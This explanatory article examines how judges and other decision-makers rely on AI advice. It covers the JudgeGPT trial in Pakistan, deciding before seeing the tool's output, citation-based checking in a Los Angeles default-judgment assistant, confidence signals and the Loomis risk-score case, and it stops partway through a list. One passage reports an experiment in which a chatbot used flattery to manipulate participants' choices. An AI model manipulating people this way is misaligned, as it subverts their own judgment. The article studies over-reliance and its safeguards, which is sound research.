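Appeals are one check on whether faster rulings were also worse. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average rate of 19. This result was only borderline significant, and it was not significant under the stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once. Still, it makes a large increase in appeals unlikely, at least within the first year.

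Appeals are a rough measure of quality, because a party must notice an error and be able to afford to challenge it. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to be several years before those outcomes are known.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses, some written before the courses and some after. GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge, without labels showing which was which. It chose the later opinion 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for controls. The estimated effect of using the tool with training was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 34, based on only 259 judges across all three groups.

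To check the model's judgment, two experienced Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model agreed with them 75.9% of the time. The model is therefore about as reliable as a single lawyer, but that isn't very reliable, since chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

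A bigger problem is that the model and the lawyers rated clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning from the text of the opinions. If JudgeGPT had led a judge to overlook a witness or a precedent, the opinion might not show it. A language model may also give higher ratings to prose that another language model has polished. The result is decent evidence that the opinions didn't become visibly worse, but weak evidence that judges decided more cases correctly.

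The trial provides even less evidence about the value of training. According to the paper's ethics appendix, giving judges AI without the targeted training may lower the quality of their opinions, but the main results don't support this. The estimated improvement for the general-course group was 40 points, larger than for judges who received the targeted training, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a large improvement or a substantial decline.

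Training might help judges keep doing their own writing. Software that detects AI-generated text flagged an average of 15% of the text in the control group's opinions. Use of JudgeGPT raised this share by an estimated 8.5 percentage points for trained judges and 28 points for the general-course group. If the difference is real, trained judges put less of the tool's writing into their rulings even though they used it much more. But only 191 judges had usable data, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

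### Did judges catch the tool's mistakes?

The trial provides no evidence on whether judges verified JudgeGPT's references, as Pakistan's Supreme Court had told them to. Mehmood and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and they don't report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated or how often judges opened its footnotes.

The closest thing to evidence about checking is how judges said they spent their time. Trained judges who used the tool reported spending about half an hour more a week on legal research and writing than controls did (standard error about an hour), against an average of 16 hours. If they had handed their research over to JudgeGPT, one might expect a clear drop. But these are self-reports, and if judges did resolve a third more cases in the same hours, they spent less time on each one.

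The trial could have answered the question because, unlike the Pakistani physician trials, it included a group that had the tool but not the training on it. Planting errors in real cases would be unethical, but the final project in both courses could have used two invented cases, one in which JudgeGPT's answer contained a false citation and left out an important precedent, and one in which its answer was sound. Comparing the 218 trained judges from the October round with the 180 general-course judges would then have shown whether six lectures made judges better at telling the flawed answer from the sound one.

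Even that result might not hold for other judges. All the participants had volunteered, while about half of Pakistan's trial judges had not. Volunteers were presumably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which could make them better at learning to use it or more inclined to trust it. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates apply only to judges who volunteered, and that courts in richer countries may differ.

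John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, accepts that the tool helps judges deal with more cases, but told IEEE Spectrum that it isn't clear whether the quality of justice has improved. He thinks AI is useful only if judges are diligent about verifying its output. Mehmood responds that the team looked for a decline in quality to match the increase in resolved cases and did not find one. That is a fair reply to the fear that standards would collapse, but it doesn't address errors that neither an appeal nor a reading of the opinion would reveal.

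Ash argues that judges already use AI, so the realistic alternative to JudgeGPT is a commercial chatbot, and according to Mehmood those frequently invented Pakistani case law. Ash thinks search and verifiable sources do more to fix hallucinations than smarter models do, and says courts should provide such safeguards and then "try to encourage the judges not to rely on it too much". Ash also notes that the team has updated both the model and the database since the period the results cover.

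The control group's heavy use of AI supports the first part of that argument, and a tool with footnotes is very probably safer than one without. The case for relying on encouragement is weaker, because the JudgeGPT course encouraged judges to verify answers and avoid risky tasks, and they still delegated substantive work in about a fifth of their prompts.

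## Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The course in Pakistan taught judges to be careful with JudgeGPT, but they could still open it before thinking about a case. A court could instead require judges to form their own view before seeing the tool's answer, so that the answer can't anchor their first view. The experiments so far suggest that this protects the first view, but that much of the benefit disappears once people see the answer.

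### The protocol

A full version has four steps:

1. The judge reads the file and hears the parties without seeing the tool's output. With no answer to accept, the judge has to look for the evidence, which guards against automation bias.
2. The judge writes down a provisional decision and the main reasons for it. This guards against anchoring. A judge who kept the view private could also come to believe, after seeing the output, that they had agreed with it all along.
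3. The judge looks at the output. This guards against under-reliance, because a judge who never looked would lose the tool's correct advice along with its mistakes.
4. The judge records the final decision, any change from the provisional one, and the reason for changing it. This should stop the judge from drifting towards the output without a reason.

The records would also help courts measure over-reliance, because they would show what the judge had decided in each case before seeing the output.

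*Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) proposes software that stores a judge's first inclination and later shows it to the judge. Judges may not want such a record to exist. Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, wants the record protected in the same way as a judge's notes and draft opinions, so that nobody can use it to profile judges. Without that protection, judges might write down whatever looked safest.

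### Mock verdicts with a faulty adviser

The experiments closest to a courtroom setting come from Spain, though the participants were lay people, not judges. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues modeled their setup on RisCanvi, software that rates how likely prison inmates in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's rating and then confirm or modify it, but don't have to state their own view first. They reportedly disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time.

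In the first experiment, 150 people each judged three invented defendants. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

Half of the participants saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgment first, and then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. They could choose high, medium or low. These are the shares who chose correctly in the third case:

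| | Judged first | Saw the wrong rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or modifying the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row compares no advice with wrong advice, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the rating. Their advantage in that row therefore doesn't show that deciding first works. Under the protocol, the decision that counts is the one the judge makes after seeing the output. Once the people who had judged first saw the rating, their share of correct answers fell to 43.2%, which is not reliably better than either figure for the other group.

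Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the machine's wrong rating outright, compared with 15 of the 76 others. But at least 17 of the 74 abandoned a correct answer, and by subtraction, 32 of the 74 finished on "medium", which counted as wrong. Many seem to have chosen a rating between what the witnesses suggested and what the machine gave. Counting only how often people accepted wrong advice would miss this.

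The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. The researchers left out the more ambiguous statements and asked participants to estimate the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the wrong rating gave an average estimate of 18, compared with 28 among those who had. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage again did not last once everyone had seen the ratings. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% got all three wrongly rated cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

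Correct advice also had an effect in the first experiment, where 63.2% of people who had already seen the correct ratings judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The second experiment showed no reliable difference of this kind.

These experiments tested a weak version of the protocol. Participants did not have to write down reasons, and the last screen asked them to confirm or modify the machine's rating, which made that rating the starting point. The protocol might work better if the form showed judges their own provisional decision and asked whether they wanted to change it.

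Agudo and colleagues still think that people should judge first and use the machine as a second opinion, and that an outside auditor or a committee should settle any disagreements. That would take a lot of extra work. In the invented example from the start, the judge and the tool disagreed in 26 of 100 cases, so the auditor or committee would have to review about a quarter of the docket.

Experiments with risk scores have not settled the matter either. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Green and Chen in which making a prediction before seeing the score made lay people slightly more accurate, and another in which the order made no detectable difference.

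### Cognitive forcing

Deciding first is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs", and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

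The best-known test with AI advice is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Because judges and doctors are hard to recruit, they gave 199 lay people a task about food. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. These are the shares who picked the right ingredient:

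| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid almost half of the damage from wrong suggestions. But they barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have answered fewer questions correctly when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop of about 5 percentage points. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

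People tend to dislike these steps, though only mildly on average. Participants rated systems with a forcing step as more complex. They rated how much they would like to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with a forcing step and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. They counted an answer as fully correct if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among people who scored low, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient.

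*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that the kind of people who work in high-stakes fields may find forcing steps more acceptable. Judges probably enjoy mental effort more than most people, but these experiments did not include judges.

Newer tests are less encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations of AI suggestions, which were meant to make people think. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest paths through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

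*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in longer conversations. Its 150 participants chatted with an AI system that used tactics such as flattery to manipulate their choices. Without any protection, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not reliably different from either of the others. The groups averaged only 30 people, so the experiment can't show that writing made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that writing helped.

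That result applies mainly to the last step of the protocol, because participants wrote after seeing the AI's message. A judge who has to explain a change of mind might think harder about it, or might just rationalize it.

### When a first view hardens

Once people have committed to an answer, they may ignore good advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's assessment.

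Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people that gap could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that reopening a finished analysis takes effort.

On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, their stubbornness helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the group that decided first was right 66% of the time, against 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the group that decided first was right 94% of the time, against 96% for the other group.

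Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, and deciding first raises accuracy by *g* when the tool is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the tool is right. Deciding first then improves overall accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, or equivalently *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

For the radiologists, *g* was 4 points and *l* was 2, so deciding first would break even with a tool that is right 67% of the time. Their tool was right for 94% of findings. In the food experiment, *g* was 19 and *l* about 5, so the break-even point was near 79%. These numbers are rough, especially for the radiologists, but they suggest that deciding first helps most with mediocre tools and can do harm with excellent ones. Someone who values judges' independent thinking for its own sake might accept a small loss of accuracy to preserve it.

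Experts sometimes change their first answer after seeing the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who first answered using only conventional resources scored 75%, and 82% after consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. The software showed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on both views, which may have made it easier for these doctors to change their answers than it was for the radiologists.

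Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, 3 points higher than those who decided first. That gap could be chance, but the AI-first group also did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI scored higher than most doctors and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice.

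The study also found that the AI can anchor on the human's answer. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a small sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not been given a doctor's answers. A judge who tells a chatbot "I'm inclined to deny bail" and then asks for its answer may therefore get the same view back. Court software should withhold the judge's provisional decision from the tool until the tool has produced its own answer.

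### Time

Deciding first may not take much longer if people would have studied the case anyway. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in how long the radiologists spent. The doctors in Everett's trial took 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who strayed from the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

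The bigger problem is that a judge may not have time to form a sound view. For *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. The task required no specialist knowledge. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all.

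People given 30 minutes wrote better essays and remembered the documents better when they began without the model, but people given 10 minutes wrote better essays when they had it from the start. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably could not have told which arrangement worked better for them.

Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check a debt case. If Zhi's result applies to them, requiring them to decide first would worsen their decisions unless the court also gave them more time. Courts this short of time are also the most likely to skip the initial decision. In Everett's trial, six doctors strayed from the procedure even though the session was supervised, and all six were among the 43 who had to decide first. Software could hide the tool's answer until the judge enters a provisional decision,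 but a hurried judge could enter anything.

### Judge Rodriguez's chambers

In part of their work, some judges already decide before they use AI. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided on his judgment. He does this in areas of law he knows particularly well.

Deciding first keeps the draft from swaying the outcome, but it gives less protection to the judge's reasons. Judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they try to justify it, but a language model can write a fluent justification for either side. Rodriguez's expertise should help him notice a bad argument. The protocol also requires him to write down his main reasons before he asks for the draft, which would give him something to compare it with.

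Rodriguez has also tried keeping his own drafting completely separate from the AI's. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how he wrote 130 pages of findings of fact and conclusions of law in the traditional way, and had an AI tool draft findings of fact only after he released that order. He says the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten.

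But to save those eight months, he would have had to start from the AI's draft and lose the protection of deciding first. Some judges work that way. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that starting with a draft and then adding facts and case law always saves time. He also warns his staff not to let AI replace their judgment.

### When the tool shapes the file

Even when Rodriguez decides before asking for a draft, AI may already have influenced what he knows about the case. He usually begins preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He might also ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He described uploading all the evidence for a large age discrimination case and asking the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory.

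Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and that AI is "just an extra set of eyes". Without AI, a law clerk would spend between 30 minutes and an hour on the timeline, so Rodriguez would often rely on someone else's selection anyway. But hiding a tool's recommendation does not fix omissions in its summary. If a timeline leaves out a warning letter, the judge will form a provisional view without it and record that view as independent.

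Dominguez Braswell uses the term "micro-judgments" for the small choices that go into preparing a case, such as which facts deserve attention and how to frame the issue. Current AI tools make many of these choices in seconds and present only a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations, and proposes software that would ask the judge to frame the issue before offering anything, then show that framing beside the parties' own.

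Dominguez Braswell already uses custom instructions to make existing tools pause for reflection, but reports that they work "imperfectly and inconsistently". The essay also warns that a badly designed pause could harden a judge's first instinct or slow the judge down, and calls for testing. It appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to courts, though it criticizes how most such tools work.

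A judge can apply the same idea without new software by reading the main filings and listing the disputed facts before asking the tool for a timeline. This is realistic for a 55-page debt file. When the evidence includes thousands of pages of testimony, the judge can't read it all first, so they must be able to check what the tool selected and left out.

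## Citations, checklists and confidence signals

A judge who can't read the whole file before using a tool needs answers that are quick to check. If checking an answer takes as much work as producing one, a busy judge can only trust the tool or ignore it. Judges should therefore over-rely on a tool less when its answers are easier to check than to produce.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the idea with a maze, a task that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) used in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Finding it could take a person minutes, but if the system draws its route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

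Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of AI explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. Four of the 24 involved pretrial detention or reoffending. A list of the factors behind a risk score can show a judge how the tool arrived at the score, but not whether the defendant will commit a crime.

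In medical research, Lyell and Coiera (*Automation bias and verification complexity*, 2017) reviewed studies of automation bias and found it in tasks where the advice was complicated to verify, even when people had only one task to do.

### The Default Assistant trial

Debt cases in Los Angeles suit this approach because finding a payment date in a 55-page file takes much longer than checking one. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. Only 6% of defendants respond, so usually nobody else points out mistakes in the creditor's papers.

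Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have barred judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, and in 32%, the court should have made the creditor correct the papers first. Three law students reviewed each case independently, and the audit took the majority view as correct.

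The Default Assistant covers seven legal requirements. Under each explanation, it shows the quotations it relied on, with links to the highlighted passages in the original file. For the date of the last payment, for example, a reviewer sees the sentence from the complaint that states it. When the team changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

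In the trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, as decided at random. They had up to ten minutes per case to mark each requirement as satisfied or not. Both groups took the same 80-minute training, which a court attorney had helped design, and worked through the same on-screen checklist. Neither the training nor the checklist can therefore explain the gap between the groups. These are the shares of correct decisions:

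| Requirement | Without assistant | With assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |

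On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds per requirement to 37. At that speed, seven requirements take a little over four minutes, which is about as long as the court's staff have. Accuracy rose most on three requirements where a reviewer must search many pages for a specific fact, as the principle predicts.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because most cases met most of the requirements. A reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as the students with the assistant. The published rates for each requirement imply these totals, out of 1,428 decisions per group:

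| | Without assistant | With assistant | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound requirements rejected | 145 | 77 | 0 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 | 89 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 | 89 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound requirements. They caught 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it. Six of the eight additional defects caught were requests for more than the complaint allowed. Students caught one fewer defect involving the debtor's address when they had the assistant. The software marked unanswered requirements as satisfied, so students may have missed some defects because they ran out of time.

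For a debtor whose wages are at stake, a missed defect is the more serious error. This court also makes that error, as it had refused none of the 92 requests in the audit's random sample. Worledge and colleagues point out that the unaided students rejected far more requests than the court does, so the assistant had less room to improve on their work. The assistant might therefore help real court staff catch many more defects, but the trial didn't test that.

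Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Across the requirements, students sometimes over-relied on the assistant, accepting wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. This affected only a few cases per requirement, and students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

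No group received the recommendations without citations, so it is unclear whether the citations helped students catch mistakes. Students might have caught just as many without the citations, thanks to their training and the generous time limit. They also used the assistant for only one session, and reliance could grow over months. The team plans a year-long study with the court.

Another experiment gives some support to tools that point people to the original text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students legal complaints with AI-generated highlighting or summaries. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% without a measured drop in quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, according to Worledge and colleagues. With highlighting, readers still have the original in front of them and can see what the software did not highlight.

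### Checklists

Worledge and colleagues suggest that the on-screen checklist may have helped both groups of students. They note that the court's standard procedure has no such list, and they cite research on surgical checklists. Because everyone in the trial had the checklist, the trial can't show how much it helped.

A study of family judges comes closer to an answer, though it didn't involve AI. The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges created a "benchcard" for the first hearing after the authorities remove a child from home. The card lists questions for judges to ask the people in the courtroom and to ask themselves about their own possible biases. The council reported the results in *Right from the Start* (2011). Researchers followed about 500 children whose cases came before 20 judges, ten with the card and ten without, according to Youth Today. When judges used the card,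 45% more children returned to their parents or went to live with relatives, the council announced in *Study Finds New Guidelines Help Judges Better Serve Abused and Neglected Children*.

This is rare evidence from real judges, but the card may not account for the whole effect. According to CEBC's *Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard (PPH Benchcard)*, judges attend training on implicit bias and structural racism before they first use the card. With only ten judges in each group, a few unusual ones could also have caused much of the difference. The result doesn't show whether the judges' different decisions were correct. The council wanted fewer children in foster care, but sending a child home can be a mistake.

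A checklist helps a judge review automated advice by replacing the broad question of whether a recommendation is right, which has no obvious starting point, with specific ones. For example, the judge can answer "Does a sworn declaration support this address?" by checking one document.

### Why an explanation is not evidence

Many AI tools explain their answers, and it seems reasonable to expect that a bad explanation will expose a bad answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this on 308 American adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions after seeing an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. These are the shares who gave the same answer as the AI:

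| What the AI's response included | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers in the top row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a court would want. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

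The difference probably arises because a passage in a court file exists independently of the machine, so a reader can look it up and check whether it supports the answer. An account of the machine's reasoning is more output from the same system, which can also write a plausible account for a wrong answer.

Explanations can help when they contain something the reader can check. Some of the explanations in Kim's study contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83% when it was consistent.

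Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to hard science and math problems. The participants had no means of checking the answers, half of which were wrong. With no explanation, they accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. When shown an argument that the answer was correct, they accepted 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. When shown arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

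Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". That seems too strong, since those explanations raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the differences are uncertain. Still, showing both sides was the only approach that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. It also suits courts, where judges are used to hearing both sides. A tool that drafts a ruling could also set out the losing side's best argument, with citations.

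Better models may not solve the problem. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate of the seven models tended to do worst, mainly because their justifications for wrong answers were more convincing. Most of the readers were language models, which agreed only moderately with the 19 students in a smaller test. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact check, did help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

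People often don't open the sources they are given. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that few people inspect the evidence behind AI answers. Unopened citations can also do harm. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random, though people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

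Opening a source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the AI was wrong, Kim's participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24% if they hadn't. The links led to whole web pages, where the relevant sentence could be hard to find. The Default Assistant makes this easier by showing the quotation and highlighting it on the original page. If a tool gives only a case name, the judge has to find the relevant passage.

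### Confidence signals

A tool can also show how likely each answer is to be right, so that users know which answers to check most carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each doctor assessed six written cases adapted from real ones and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

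One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw ChatGPT's measured accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation came with a colored light and a confidence rating, which averaged the confidence of three language models, including GPT-5.1 itself. Under the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

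Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the group's earlier trial, so the signals may have offset about half of that drop, although the two trials used different doctors and AI models. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be very small.

The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear from the overall score whether doctors became better at telling good advice from bad or simply more suspicious. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, general suspicion would raise the score far more than it would with a tool that is right 90% of the time.

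A confidence signal can do harm when it shows green for a wrong answer. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and a judge who checks every case catches 4 of them. The court then adds a signal that marks each case green or red, and the judge stops checking the green ones. If the signal is red for 7 of the errors and the judge catches all 7, it is a clear improvement. If it is red for only 3, the judge catches fewer errors than before and probably feels more confident about the rest.

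Planted errors may be unusually easy for this kind of confidence light to detect. The researchers wrote them into the recommendations, so the three models were rating errors they wouldn't have produced themselves. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may share it and rate it highly. The trial would be more convincing if the doctors had also faced errors that ChatGPT had made by itself.

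Other research on confidence signals is less encouraging. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores led people to trust an AI system more appropriately but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues found that wording justifications to match the model's confidence did not help readers catch errors. A court would probably do better with a signal that points to something a judge can check, such as "two documents give different payment dates", than with a color alone.

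### Errors that no citation reveals

A citation shows what a tool found, but not what it missed. For example, an assistant might correctly quote the date of the last payment from the complaint but overlook a bank statement showing that the debtor stopped paying two years earlier. The reviewer could quickly confirm that the quotation is accurate and then wrongly approve a claim that was filed too late.

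This could happen with the Default Assistant, which retrieves only four or ten pages of the file for each question. The team reports that it rarely missed relevant pages, but that was in the 20 cases used to develop the assistant. A recommendation of "Not Satisfied" is also hard to check because no quotation can prove that evidence is absent, so the reviewer has to search the file.

People may also assume that nothing is wrong when a tool gives no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert. Legal summaries carry a similar risk. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on judicial tasks in Korea, covers omissions that leave a summary "directionally correct, materially incomplete".

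A second AI system may not catch the omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models had to score a flawed note below an otherwise identical sound one, which they would do half the time by chance. Depending on the setup, they did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of notes with a missing fact. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

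Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped detect omissions. The better of two versions of this method detected only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes. Human reviewers may not have the same difficulty with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

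*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers that uses a similar method. A deposition is a record of sworn testimony before trial and can run to hundreds of pages. The software extracts a list of facts from it, each with a page and line number, and shows the user which ones are missing from an AI-written summary. The user can click on each missing fact. But a language model also makes the list, so the software can't flag an omission if the list lacks that fact too. The researchers haven't tested whether lawyers catch more omissions with the prototype.

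A judge who has already listed the disputed facts from the filings could look for each of those in the summary instead. The Default Assistant's checklist does something similar for its seven requirements. With either list, reviewers may never look for a defect that isn't on it. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would change what creditors have to prove. If they adopt it and nobody updates the software, a reviewer could check every citation and still approve a case that fails the new test.

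## Warnings, default recommendations and duties to give reasons

Judges can't check a risk score against the case file, so courts and legislatures have written rules to influence how judges use the scores. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required each score to come with written cautions, and required judges to give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to the score and asked judges to explain any departure from it.

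### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with COMPAS scores, which rate three kinds of risk on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

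Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret, which made the scores hard to challenge. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not treat it as the determining factor, or use it to decide how severe a sentence to give or whether to imprison someone.

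A judge probably could not follow all of this, because deciding that an offender is too dangerous for supervision in the community usually means deciding on prison.

Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to include these cautions:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
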